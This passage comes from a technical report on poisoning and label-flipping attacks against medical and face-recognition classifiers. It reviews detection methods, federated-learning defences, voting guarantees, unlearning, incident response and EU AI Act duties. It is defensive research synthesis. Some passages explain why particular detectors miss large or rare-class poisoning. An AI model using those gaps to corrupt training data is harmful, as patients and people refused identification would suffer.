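| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

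In the last row, both methods failed although the backdoor worked on 97.2% of triggered images. Tamang's software flags a cluster only if it holds at most 35% of the images under its label. With 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, half of the images under the target label were poisoned, so the poisoned cluster was probably too large to be flagged.

Tamang does not explain why spectral signatures failed, but the reason may be geometric. The method scores each image by its distance from the average. When half of the images are poisoned, the average lies midway between the two halves, so clean and poisoned images are about equally far from it.

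The methods can also raise false alarms. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, clustering flagged 1,731 images in one run, 1,499 in another and none in the other three. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports that some clean sets of images looked more suspicious than sets that contained backdoor images. A flagged cluster is a reason to inspect the images but does not prove an attack.

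These results don't show that either method can find a lost class. All of Tamang's attacks used a visible patch, and the study reports only overall accuracy on images without it. Chen and colleagues suggest that clustering works because a backdoored model can still distinguish ordinary members of the two classes, so poisoned images remain close to their true class. A model that has lost a class can't make that distinction, so its representations of relabelled pneumonia X-rays may lie among those of healthy ones, where neither method would find them.

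### Looking for wrong labels instead of triggers

A label check is better suited to a lost class, but it shouldn't rely on a model that learned from the suspect labels. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) examines a backdoor attack that changes 3% of CIFAR-10's labels and none of its training images. The trigger appears only when the model is in use, so finding the poison means finding wrong labels, much as with a lost class. In the version that made the model mistake dogs for cats, the attack changed the labels of 1,416 dog images, or 28% of that class.

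One check finds the 20 most similar images for each training image and counts how many have a different label. How well it works depends on the model used to measure similarity. With a network trained on the poisoned labels, the check had an AUROC of 0.546, barely better than chance, because the network had learned to represent the mislabelled dogs as similar to cats. With DINOv2, a public image model not trained on those labels, the AUROC was 0.967.

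This check can backfire when most of a class is mislabelled. Suppose an attacker relabels 75% of the images of a rare disease as healthy, and the nearest neighbours of each image all show the same disease. About three-quarters of a correctly labelled image's neighbours then have a different label from it, compared with one-quarter for a mislabelled image. The check would flag the correctly labelled images, and a developer who deleted them would complete the attack by removing the last correct examples of the disease. DINOv2 may also be worse at telling diseases apart than at telling dogs from cats.

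A better detection score didn't always lead to a safer model. Confident Learning, another detection method, had a higher AUROC than Dey and Islam's preferred check on two of four class pairs. But in the dog and cat test, the model retrained after Confident Learning's deletions was still fooled 2.6 times as often as the one retrained after the preferred check. After any clean-up, the tester should retrain the model and measure every class again.

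In federated learning, the coordinator has to look for unusual model updates. *SpectralKrum* (2025) finds that updates from participants with flipped labels can look much like those from honest participants, which weakens a defence that searches for unusual directions. Some simpler ways of combining updates kept final accuracy high, but accuracy can stay high even when a class has been lost.

Searching for triggers doesn't help when the attack doesn't use one. *From Detection to Correction* (Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which five vision-language models vote on whether a face picture contains a trigger, such as a sticker or unusual make-up. The researchers report that it found and corrected every poisoned image in their tests. Other defences reconstruct the trigger from the model, so they also work only if the attack uses one.

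### Telling an attack from drift, bias or honest error

Low sensitivity shows that something is wrong but not why. The tester should first check whether someone has changed the threshold, then consider data drift, a change in the patients or images that reach the system, for example after a hospital buys a new scanner. Running the earlier and current models on both earlier and recent images helps distinguish drift from a change in the model.

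| Likely cause | Earlier model, earlier images | Current model, earlier images | Earlier model, recent images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | Normal | Normal | Low |
| Change in the model | Normal | Low | Normal |
| Older bias, or corruption that predates both models | Low | Low | Low |

If the model has changed or the gap is old, the next step is to check the training labels. For a diagnostic model, the tester can compare them with the radiologists' original reports. If a report describes pneumonia but the label reads "no finding", the error arose after the radiologist wrote the report, through faulty software, a clerical mistake or a deliberate change. If the report also misses the pneumonia, the error more likely came from the radiologist's reading. Biased underdiagnosis would tend to appear in reports by several radiologists over many years.

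Another clue is how difficult the mislabelled images are to read. Readers make most of their honest mistakes on faint or ambiguous cases, so if wrong labels are just as common among obvious pneumonias, difficulty doesn't explain them. A software fault could also produce this pattern, but the affected reports would usually share a phrase, or the errors would start with a particular software version. An attacker could imitate honest mistakes by relabelling only ambiguous cases, so errors concentrated in those cases don't rule out an attack.

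If the labels are correct, the developer can train a new model on the same data with the same settings. If the new model recognises the class, the fault is probably in the old model file or in how that model was trained. If the new model also misses the class, the more likely causes are too few examples or a disease that is hard to see in the images, though altered training images could have the same effect.

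## How to protect training data, labels and model files

No single measure covers every entry point, so a developer needs several. For example, a hospital that locks its label file prevents later changes but may still train on labels that were already wrong. The table lists the measures by what they stop.

| Measure | What it can stop | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signatures | Changes to labels, data splits or model files after signing | Labels that were already wrong |
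| Second readings | Wrong labels from annotators, software or honest mistakes | Mistakes that both readers make |
| Robust aggregation in federated training | Updates that differ sharply from the others | Small, steady changes |
| Voting by separately trained models | Any corruption, up to a proven number of examples | Larger corruption, and often smaller corruption of rare classes |
| Controls outside the model | Harm to people after a class has been lost | Errors that nobody notices |

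### Custody of files

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a widely used method, produces 256 bits for a file of any size. The same file always has the same hash, but changing a single character alters about half of the hash's bits. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. If someone changes a label from "pneumonia" to "no finding", the label file's hash no longer matches the one the hospital recorded, and the training software can stop before training begins.

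An attacker who can edit the label file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. The data manager can therefore sign the hash with a private key kept on a separate device. The training software then checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, an attacker can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

A signature shows only that someone with the key approved this exact file. If an annotator marked some pneumonias as "no finding" before the manager signed the file, the signature covers those wrong labels too.

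The data split, which is the list of images used for training, validation and testing, also needs a signature. Otherwise someone could leave every label correct but move all the X-rays of children with pneumonia out of the test set, and the test would no longer show whether the model recognises such cases. For a model file, the operator can compare the hash taken straight after training with the hash of the installed file. This would expose an edit like the one Zehavi and colleagues made to FaceNet's last layer, but not an edit the supplier made before signing the model.

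Hashes can also protect image collections that are published as lists of web addresses. If the list includes a hash of each image, a developer can reject any image that has changed since publication, for example because someone bought an expired domain and replaced the images on it. The developer will also lose some harmless images, because recompressing an image changes its hash.

Legitimate corrections also change the hash, so the hospital has to sign a new version of the label file after each round of corrections. If it keeps the old versions, it can count how many labels of each class changed. In the earlier example of 50,000 X-rays, comparing the old and new versions would show that the rare disease had gone from 200 labels to 50. The hospital can do this without a radiologist, as long as it has a version from before the attack.

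### Second readings

If the labels were wrong from the start, someone has to look at the images again. Hospitals can't do this for every image, so they should begin with the diseases where a missed case does the most harm.

People checking the labels also have to look among the images marked healthy, where the relabelled cases now are. In the rare-disease example, a random sample of 1,000 images would contain only about three of the 150 the attacker relabelled.

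An automated check can reduce the number of images a radiologist has to reread. Suppose it flags 90% of wrong labels and 5% of correct ones. The example has 650 wrong labels, 500 from ordinary errors and 150 from the attacker. The check would flag about 585 of them, along with about 2,470 correct labels. A radiologist would then reread about 3,050 images instead of 50,000 and would see about 135 of the attacker's 150. Real checks may do better or worse, and a hospital can't use Dey and Islam's AUROC of 0.967 on everyday photographs to predict how many of its own errors a check would find.

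For new images of a high-stakes disease, two people can assign labels separately, with a third to settle disagreements, so that one dishonest annotator can't remove the class alone. If each reader misses 10% of pneumonias and their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1%. The real figure is higher because faint cases mislead both readers. The second reader should not see the first label, because they might defer to it as people do to a computer's suggestion.

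The hospital can also compare how often annotators mark a disease. Suppose each of 20 annotators receives 1,000 randomly assigned X-rays, of which 4% show pneumonia. Each should mark about 40, with a standard deviation of about 6. An annotator who relabels half of their pneumonia cases will mark only about 20, which is unlikely to happen by chance. The comparison is nearly useless for a disease that appears in 0.4% of X-rays, because an honest annotator would receive no cases about 2% of the time. Among 20 honest annotators, the chance that at least one would report none is roughly 30%.

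For such diseases, the hospital can mix X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis into each annotator's work to check their labels. An annotator who mislabels half of all cases has a 3% chance of labelling five in a row correctly.

Comparing hospitals is harder because their patients differ. A cancer centre should report more cancers than a local clinic, so an unusual rate justifies only rereading some of that site's images.

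### Defences for federated training

In federated training, the coordinator receives only model updates, and if it simply averages them, one extreme update can change the shared model a lot. Robust aggregation limits the effect of extreme values.

The simplest form takes the median of each parameter. If five hospitals send the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and −9, the average is −1 and the median is 1.0, so the extreme value has almost no effect. But the median can also remove useful information. If another parameter helps to recognise a disease that only one hospital treats, the hospitals might send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 2. The average is 0.4 and the median is 0, so that hospital's value has no effect on the shared model.

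*GShield* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) presents a defence that first learns what normal updates look like. In the opening rounds, it scores how similar the participants' updates are in direction and sorts the participants into two clusters. It treats the denser cluster as honest and records the average and spread of its similarity scores. In later rounds, it rejects any update whose score is too far from that average.

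The researchers tested GShield with 50 participants, some of whom relabelled one class as another. They compared it with four older defences (the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and FLAME). The table gives the sensitivity for the relabelled class after five opening rounds without an attack.

| Data | Malicious participants | Best older defence | GShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darknet traffic | 5% | 36.2% | 79.5% |
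| Darknet traffic | 25% | 0.2% | 76.8% |
| Network intrusions | 5% | 86.3% | 91.1% |
| Network intrusions | 25% | 59.9% | 83.7% |
| Pictures of clothing | 5% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Pictures of clothing | 25% | 88.8% | 92.3% |
| Handwritten digits | 5% | 97.0% | 99.2% |
| Handwritten digits | 25% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

In the second row, the older defences lost the class completely, but their overall F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of alerts that are correct, was still 0.70 to 0.72. A coordinator who checked only that score might have kept the model.

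The paper's headline claim, that GShield improves the targeted class by 43% to 65%, matches the first row. These figures are percentage points from one dataset at one level of attack. When 10% of participants were malicious, the older defences did much better on the same data, and GShield's lead over the best of them fell to about 8 points. The stronger attack oddly did less damage, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs. On images, which are closer to medical use, the gains were at most 10.7 points in the settings shown.

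The tests also favored GShield because no malicious participant was active until after the opening rounds. A hospital that sends bad updates from the first day could become part of the recorded baseline. The clustering method also always produces two clusters, so GShield leaves some participants out of the opening rounds even when everyone is honest.

*AntiFLipper* (Rahman, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler signal, the accuracy that each participant reports after running the shared model on its own data. A participant with wrong labels should report lower accuracy, since a good model's predictions don't match those labels. The coordinator lowers its trust in participants that report below-average accuracy and excludes them after six rounds of very low trust.

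In the main tests, 40% of the participants swapped labels in all ten classes. AntiFLipper identified all of them and excluded no honest participants. On CIFAR-10, with the data divided unevenly, its accuracy averaged 68% over the training rounds, compared with 51% for ordinary averaging. Rahman and colleagues give no results for a single class, so these figures don't show whether AntiFLipper would prevent the loss of one class.

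Judging by its formula, AntiFLipper would probably often miss a hospital that relabels every case of a rare disease. Each round, it lowers a participant's trust by 0.1 times the square of the accuracy gap. If the disease makes up 1% of the hospital's images, relabeling it lowers the hospital's accuracy by about 1 point and its trust by about 0.00001 per round. With 100 participants, trust starts at 0.01 and has to fall below 0.0005, which would take roughly 950 rounds, and the longest experiment had 200. A malicious hospital could also report a false accuracy, which AntiFLipper can't detect without protected software at each site.

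### Do these defences reject honest hospitals?

Many defences compare updates and treat those that differ most from the rest as suspect. The survey *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) argues that such methods rely on participants having similar data, and hospitals usually don't. Rahman and colleagues concede that AntiFLipper can also exclude an honest participant whose data remain unusual.

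Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, tested this objection on medical data from real hospitals and regions, including heart disease records from four hospitals and skin lesion images from six centres. The table shows the results when all participants were honest and each site counted equally. Centred clipping shortens updates that lie far from a reference point but doesn't discard them.

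| Data | Method | Average accuracy | Worst-served site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Ordinary average | 70.9% | 66.6% |
| Heart disease | Median | 72.8% | 69.8% |
| Heart disease | Centred clipping | 73.4% | 70.7% |
| Skin lesions | Ordinary average | 49.6% | 43.8% |
| Skin lesions | Median | 44.3% | 37.1% |
| Skin lesions | Centred clipping | 49.4% | 43.5% |

The median reduced the influence of some honest hospitals. The smallest heart centre, in Switzerland, had 30 training patients and about half the influence of an equal share. The worst-served heart hospital still did better than with ordinary averaging. On skin lesions, the largest site lost influence because its updates were the most unusual, and balanced accuracy fell both on average and at the worst-served site.

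The objection is therefore right that these methods penalise unusual hospitals, but an unusual hospital isn't necessarily small, and the model doesn't always perform worse for its patients. Centred clipping barely reduced performance in either test. The study is a single-author preprint that uses simple linear models and doesn't report results for separate diseases, so it can't show whether a model would still recognise a rare disease seen mainly at a specialist hospital.

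Excluding a hospital altogether can do far more harm. When Malkani trained models without data from one of the skin centres, accuracy on that centre's patients fell by up to 42 points.

Giving larger hospitals more weight can also let one of them control the shared model. One skin centre supplied 53.4% of the training images, so a median weighted by the amount of data always equalled that centre's update, whatever the other five sent. When that centre was the attacker, accuracy fell to about 12%, close to random guessing. Small networks have fewer methods to choose from. For example, Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours, needs at least five participants to withstand one attacker.

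A coordinator could instead keep a small, carefully labelled test set with cases of every disease, measure sensitivity for each disease after every round, and undo any round that sharply lowers sensitivity for one of them. The coordinator would then judge a hospital by its effect on patients rather than by how unusual its update looks, but would again need enough test cases of rare diseases.

### Training many models and letting them vote

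Some defences come with a mathematical guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into separate groups and trains one model on each. A fixed rule assigns every example to a group based only on the example itself, so an attacker can't change where other examples go. The models then vote on each new image.

Suppose 50 models classify an X-ray, and 38 vote for pneumonia, 8 for "no finding" and 4 for a collapsed lung. Pneumonia leads "no finding" by 30 votes. Adding or deleting one training example affects only one model, and if that model switches from pneumonia to "no finding", the lead shrinks by two. After 15 such switches, the two are tied at 23 votes each, and a rule fixed in advance breaks the tie. If that rule picks pneumonia, an attacker cannot change the result by adding or deleting any 15 examples.

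Altering an example counts as two changes because it may move the example to a different group, which affects two models. The same 30-vote lead therefore protects against only seven altered examples. Levine and Feizi also designed a version for label flipping that assigns groups by the image alone, so a wrong label affects only one model and the lead protects against 15 wrong labels.

In this version, the models share features learned in an earlier training stage from all the images without their labels, so each model needs few labels of its own. The table gives results on CIFAR-10. The guarantee is the number of changes after which at least half of the test images are certain to still be classified correctly.

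| Models | Training images per class for each model | Basic version: accuracy | Basic version: guarantee | Label version: accuracy | Label version: guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 70.2% | 9 additions or deletions | 90.9% | 25 wrong labels |
| 250 | 20 | 55.7% | 5 additions or deletions | 90.3% | 124 wrong labels |
| 1,000 | 5 | 44.5% | None | 89.0% | 392 wrong labels |

Splitting the training data among more models allows a larger guarantee, but each model learns from fewer examples. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but a disease with 500 images would leave each of 50 models only ten on average. If most of the models fail to learn the disease from so few images, they will outvote the rest, and the defence itself will make the combined classifier miss the disease, even without an attack.

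A larger class doesn't remove this conflict. Even when all k models agree, the guarantee can't exceed k/2 wrong labels. To protect a class of v images against a relabelled share r, the developer needs at least 2rv models, so each model gets on average no more than

v / (2rv) = 1 / (2r)

images of the class. Protection against 5% wrong labels leaves at most ten images per model, and protection against 50% leaves one, whether the class has 500 images or 20,000. This is a worst-case calculation in which a single wrong label can always change a model's vote. Against a real attack the vote may hold up much better, but the developer can't prove that it will.

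The label version reduces the conflict considerably. With only five labelled images per class, its models averaged 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and combining their predictions by vote raised accuracy to 89%. But all ten classes contributed equally to the shared features, whereas a disease found in 500 of 100,000 X-rays might contribute very little. The guarantee also covers only wrong labels, not altered images.

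Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, argue that a similar limit applies to every defence. They conjecture that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n corrupted examples in a training set of N. They proved this for several simplified tasks but not in general, and the limit holds only up to a constant factor.

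As a rough illustration, suppose a learner needs ten images of a disease and has 100,000 X-rays. If one X-ray in five shows the disease, the learner needs about 50 random X-rays to see ten cases, and the limit is about 2,000 corrupted examples. If one in 200 shows it, the learner needs about 2,000 X-rays, and the limit is about 50 corrupted examples. Both limits equal a tenth of the X-rays that show the disease, which fits the earlier finding that the share of a class that is relabelled matters more than the number of wrong labels.

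The conjecture also suggests that the defence could be improved by finding methods that learn from fewer examples. Wang and colleagues trained on copies of the images altered in different ways, which doubled the guarantee on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on a set of traffic signs, with no loss of accuracy.

The extra computation is manageable. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) made each model smaller as the number of models grew. On 1.28 million small photographs, 16 models took 2.9 hours to train, versus 5.3 hours for one large model, but they took about six to eight times as long to classify the test images. Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of models by dividing the dataset's size by the number of examples the task requires. A developer worried about a rare disease should apply this rule to the cases of that disease.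 If a model needs 100 cases to learn the disease, 500 cases support only five models, and even a unanimous vote of five is safe against only two wrong labels.

### Defences that discard rare cases

A program can have trouble telling a poisoned example from a rare but genuine case, because both are hard for a model to learn. Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured the consequences with EPIc, a defence that repeatedly deletes training examples that stand apart from the rest. They trained a model to detect blond hair in celebrity photographs, in which blond men were the rarest group.

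EPIc almost completely stopped the backdoor in the data, but it deleted pictures of blond men at about the same rate as poisoned pictures. Accuracy on the group the classifier handled worst was 40.5%. When the researchers prevented EPIc from deleting any pictures of the rare group, that accuracy rose to 54.8% and the attack still failed. Overall accuracy was about 94% in both cases.

The opposite approach, giving extra weight to examples that a first model gets wrong, helps the attacker. Some training methods do this in the hope of helping neglected groups. The researchers tested one such method on bird photographs, using the subpopulation attack of Jagielski and colleagues. The method gave extra weight to 95% of the rarest group and 98% of the poisoned examples. The targeted group's accuracy fell by 31%, compared with 1% when the researchers kept the poisoned examples from receiving extra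 weight. A hospital that uses such a method to correct poor results for a small group of patients could strengthen an attack on that group. Combining the two approaches didn't solve the problem either.

These experiments concern rare groups within a class, but the same difficulty probably arises when the class itself is a rare disease. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) proposes looking for abnormal examples separately within each patient group of each class, so that the program doesn't compare a child's X-ray with those of adults. The method then removes suspicious examples from one group at a time and tests the retrained model on clean data. A hospital can also have a radiologist review flagged images before deleting any. Correcting a wrong label or keeping a genuine rare case gives the model another correct example of a class that has few.

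### Controls outside the model

Some controls limit the harm even if every other measure fails. In diagnosis, the most useful one is to have a reader record a finding before seeing the model's output. In a study by Taib and colleagues, readers found far more of the cancers that the AI had missed when they worked without it. The software can enforce this order by hiding its result until the reader has entered a decision.

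Independent reading gives up part of the time that AI saves, so a programme might use it only for some exams. A random 5% of the 100,000 women in the earlier example would include about 30 cancers. A clean model would miss about three of these and the poisoned one about 27. If the independent reader catches 70% of the misses, the programme would record about two confirmed cancers that the reader caught and the model missed if the model is clean, and about 19 if it is poisoned. Checking so few exams would protect few women directly, but 19 such misses would give the programme strong grounds to stop using the model.

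At a door or a benefits office, people need a second identity check that doesn't use the face, such as a badge with a PIN or an official who inspects a document. It must be hard for impostors to pass, or they will fail the face check on purpose to reach the easier one. It should take genuine users little time. The operator should record who uses it, because the system may have stopped recognizing someone who needs it every week.

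A watchlist has no such alternative at the camera. Police can only supplement it with other methods, such as giving officers photographs of the highest-priority people on the list.

Automatic updates can make a template drift away from its owner. The simplest safeguard is to keep the original enrolment pictures and always accept a match with them. Another is to cap the template's total drift from the enrolled version, as well as the size of each update. In the earlier example, a cap just below 30 degrees would keep the impostor out and still let the owner in.

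A cap also blocks some honest updates. Someone who reaches the cap should enrol again in front of an official who checks another proof of identity. The official should keep the old template until the new one has worked on several different days, so that a bad enrolment doesn't lock the person out.

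## What to do once a class has been lost, and what the law requires

Suppose a routine check shows that a breast screening model found only three of ten known cancers. The hospital should act before it knows whether somebody attacked the model. In the earlier example with 100,000 exams a year, a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 10% adds about nine missed cancers a week, whatever the cause.

### Stopping the harm

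The hospital first repeats the test on new trusted cases with confirmed diagnoses. It also checks the threshold and the software that displays the result, since a wrong setting in either can look like a lost class and takes minutes to correct. If the second test fails too, the hospital stops using the model to rule out that disease and falls back on human readers for those exams, who no longer see the model's output for the disease.

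The model can stay in use only for other diseases it has just passed a test on, because someone who could change the labels of one disease could probably change others. The hospital should also tell the supplier the same day, so that other customers can check their copies.

When the system at a staff entrance fails to recognize an employee, the response depends on whether the fault is in that employee's stored template or in the model. A damaged template affects only that employee. A faulty model may also miss others, so the operator should send anyone who fails to match to a second identity check until it has tested the model on all staff.

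### Preserving evidence and dating the loss

Before anyone repairs the system, the operator should copy the installed model, all earlier versions, the thresholds, the training labels, the data splits, the templates and the logs of who changed them. It should store the copies where nobody with access to the original files can alter them. It also has to stop automatic deletion. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, requires the logs of high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, but logs kept only that long would not cover a loss that lasts a year.

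The operator can also use stored versions to find when the loss began. The operator runs the trusted cases through the middle version, then repeats the test in the earlier half if the class is already lost, or in the later half if it is not. With 16 versions, four tests are enough to find the first faulty one, provided that the class stayed lost.

Without old versions, the operator has to rely on patient records. In the example, confirmed cancers among the women the model flags fall from 45 a month to 5. The total number of women flagged is a poor guide, because it falls only from about 459 a month to 419.

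In federated learning, the coordinator can also try to find out which hospital caused the loss. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) presents a method that starts from one misclassified input and works back through the shared models and hospital updates from training, which the server must have saved. The researchers also found that two older tracing methods, built for centrally stored data, did less well when the training data were unbalanced, as they are with a rare disease.

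*UTrace* (2024) describes a tool that ranks contributors by their responsibility for a misclassification, and tests it on ten attacks, mostly with ten contributors. A high rank doesn't prove intent, because a hospital with faulty labelling software could rank as high as a malicious one.

### Restore, retrain or patch

The right repair depends on what the attacker or the error corrupted.

| Corrupted part | Repair |
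|---|---|
| Model file, after training | Reinstall the signed copy from before the change |
| Training labels or images | Correct them and retrain, starting from a model older than the corruption |
| One site's updates in federated learning | Return to the last sound version and continue without that site's faulty updates |
| Stored template | Restore the earlier template or enrol the person again |

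Only the second case requires a full new training run, which developers may be tempted to avoid. Machine unlearning, which they also use to honour deletion requests, is meant to take less computation.

*Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues, 2024) tested eight unlearning methods under generous conditions. Each method received a complete list of the poisoned examples and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training. None consistently matched retraining from scratch.

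One attack on CIFAR-10 altered 750 images and lowered the network's accuracy to 81.7%. Further training on the clean images, the simplest repair method, raised accuracy to 87.7%, compared with 89.2% for retraining. Two other methods reduced its accuracy to chance. Further training usually failed to remove the error caused by attacks on a few chosen images, even though overall accuracy stayed close to normal.

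Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. Poisoned examples move a model further than ordinary examples do, and they move it in directions that training on clean examples hardly affects. Most of these attacks altered the images and kept the labels, so the results don't apply directly to attacks that use wrong labels.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) studied a problem closer to a lost class. They swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs in CIFAR-10, and in a separate test they planted a backdoor trigger. They assumed that the developer had found only part of the bad data, as is normal after a real attack.

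When labels had been swapped, retraining without the swapped examples helped steadily more as the developer found more of them. With a trigger, retraining didn't help until the developer had found at least 80% of the poisoned images. This difference makes sense because wrong labels, unlike triggers, have to compete with correct examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024), which also studied triggers, found that full retraining on partly cleaned data removed only 41% of the poison, compared with 94% for its own unlearning method.

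The evidence on swapped labels counts against unlearning. One method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, weakens the parameters that matter most for the bad examples. Goel and colleagues found that it removed the trigger when the developer had identified only 10% of the poisoned images, but that it did nothing to repair the damage from swapped labels. Confusion between two classes is spread over many parameters, rather than the few that a trigger depends on. Removing the trigger from the CIFAR-10 network also lowered its overall accuracy by about nine points. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on flipped labels, and one of its methods stopped preserving accuracy when the number of wrong labels rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

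Retraining on corrected labels is therefore safer than unlearning for a lost class, as long as the developer finds enough of the wrong labels. How the developer handles those labels also matters. In the rare-disease example, an attacker relabelled 150 of 200 X-rays as healthy. The table shows how much of the class stays mislabelled after a partial clean-up.

| Wrong labels found | Still wrong if the developer deletes those images | Still wrong if the developer corrects their labels |
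|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 75 | 60% | 37.5% |
| 105 | 47% | 22.5% |
| 135 | 23% | 7.5% |

By the earlier calculation, a model tends to recognise a class again once fewer than half of its examples are mislabelled. To reach that point, the developer has to find more than two-thirds of the mislabelled examples if they are deleted, but only more than one-third if their labels are corrected.

A hospital that bought its model may have no training data and no earlier version to restore, and retraining can take weeks. In the meantime, lowering the threshold for the affected disease may recover some missed cases, because a poisoned model sometimes still gives sick patients higher scores than healthy ones. This also causes more false alarms, so the hospital has to measure both effects on trusted cases before it relies on the change.

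After any repair, the developer retests every class and patient group on cases not used in the repair. The hospital can then run the model for a few weeks without showing anyone its output. In the example, four weeks of screening include about 46 cancers, which is enough to detect a fall in sensitivity from 90% to 70%, but not a fall to 80%.

### Re-reading a year of screening

Repairing the model doesn't help the people it has already cleared. Suppose the hospital discovers after a year that the screening model found 60 of 600 cancers and cleared 94,970 women, 540 of whom had cancer. If new readers examine all those women's mammograms and find every cancer, they read about 176 mammograms for each cancer found. If they find only 70% of the cancers, as the human reader did in the earlier example, they read about 251. At an assumed 50 mammograms an hour, the work takes about 1,900 hours.

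The hospital can reach most of these women much sooner by running a sound model over the 94,970 exams and having readers start with the ones it flags. A model with 90% sensitivity would flag about 480 of the 540 missed cancers. If it also flags 5% of the healthy women, readers first review about 5,200 exams, one in 11 of which shows a cancer. That takes about 104 hours. The remaining 89,800 exams contain about 60 cancers, or one in 1,500, and a sound model would have missed most of these anyway.

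It is harder to decide whether to re-read the second group's exams. Doing so would take readers away from current screening for months, and they would recall many healthy women for further tests. Even if the hospital doesn't re-read the exams, it owes the women in this group an explanation and should offer an early new screen to anyone who asks.

A woman whose old mammogram looks suspicious on re-reading needs a new exam at once, because re-reading can't provide a diagnosis and a cancer visible a year ago has had a year to grow. The hospital should also compare its list with the cancer registry, since some of the 540 will have been diagnosed after symptoms appeared. These women already know they have cancer, but they also need to know that it was missed on an earlier exam.

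If the model lost only one patient group, the look-back can start with that group. It should extend to neighbouring groups unless tests show they are unaffected, because Kulkarni and colleagues found in experiments that damage to one age band often spread to the next.

### People who were refused, and people nobody saw

Biometric look-backs have a different difficulty. The people most harmed may have stopped trying, so a list of recent failures leaves them out.

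In verification, the log can link each refusal to an account. The operator should look for accounts whose last recorded attempt failed, then check which enrolled people no longer use the service. A benefits office would look for people who are still entitled to payments but no longer collect them. Some will have moved away or died. Staff have to contact the others by letter, phone or visit, because they can't read messages in an app that has locked them out.

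If the operator kept the pictures from the failed attempts, it can run them through a model that works correctly. A picture that now matches the person's template is strong evidence of a wrongful refusal, and the person doesn't have to prove anything. The old embeddings can't be used for this if the model that produced them was faulty.

Redress should then reverse both the refusal and its consequences. A claimant needs the payments they missed, and a courier needs their account restored and compensation for lost work. Any record of the failures as fraud or non-compliance must also be removed, or it may count against the person later.

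When an identification system refuses someone, its log has no name to look up. At a staff entrance, badge records or shift lists can supply the name, but a police watchlist has no comparable records. When a camera fails to match a wanted person, the system treats them like any other passer-by, and privacy rules usually favour deleting passers-by's data quickly. Article 12 of the AI Act sets minimum logging requirements for systems that identify people at a distance. Of the input images, these cover only the ones that led to a match.

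Police can therefore search for missed matches only in video that somebody kept for another reason. Keeping every face in case the system turns out to be faulty would make an audit possible, but it would also create a record of everyone who walked past. Regular tests with volunteers on the watchlist are a more proportionate way to find out whether the system misses people.

### The AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act is the rule most directly aimed at poisoning. It requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning of training data and pretrained components.

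The rule doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the high-risk requirements because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, which include medical devices.

Of the five uses compared earlier, two clearly fall under these rules. A police watchlist is remote biometric identification, which Annex III lists. AI that screens for cancer normally counts as a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under Annex I. Annex III excludes systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, so phone unlocking and a typical border gate fall outside its biometric category. A face check at a welfare office most likely falls outside it too, although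 a wrong refusal there can leave someone without food or income.

Medical AI may also end up subject to fewer duties than those in Article 15. Under the 2026 amendment, the European Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already gives equal protection, and it can then limit the AI Act's requirements.

Under a further exemption for older systems, a supplier that lawfully sold one unit of a model before the rules apply can keep selling the same type until its design changes significantly. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline. The amendment's recitals don't specify whether retraining to restore a lost class counts as a significant design change. If it does, a supplier that repairs a faulty model takes on duties it could have avoided by leaving the model unchanged.

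Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents to the national authority, generally within 15 days of learning of them and within 10 if someone has died. Serious incidents include serious harm to health and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider must investigate, but it must inform the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, which is another reason to copy the model before repairing it.

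The start date of this duty is less clear. The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. The Act's general start date remains 2 August 2026, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. But the postponed provisions include those that define a high-risk system, so the duty probably has little practical effect until they apply. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) still gives August 2026 as the start date. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports that the Commission took comments on the draft until 7 November 2025 and planned to issue a final version afterwards.

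### Data protection, device reporting and compensation

Other EU laws already apply. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to health data and to biometric data used to identify people. An organisation needs a specific legal ground, such as explicit consent or medical care, to process either.

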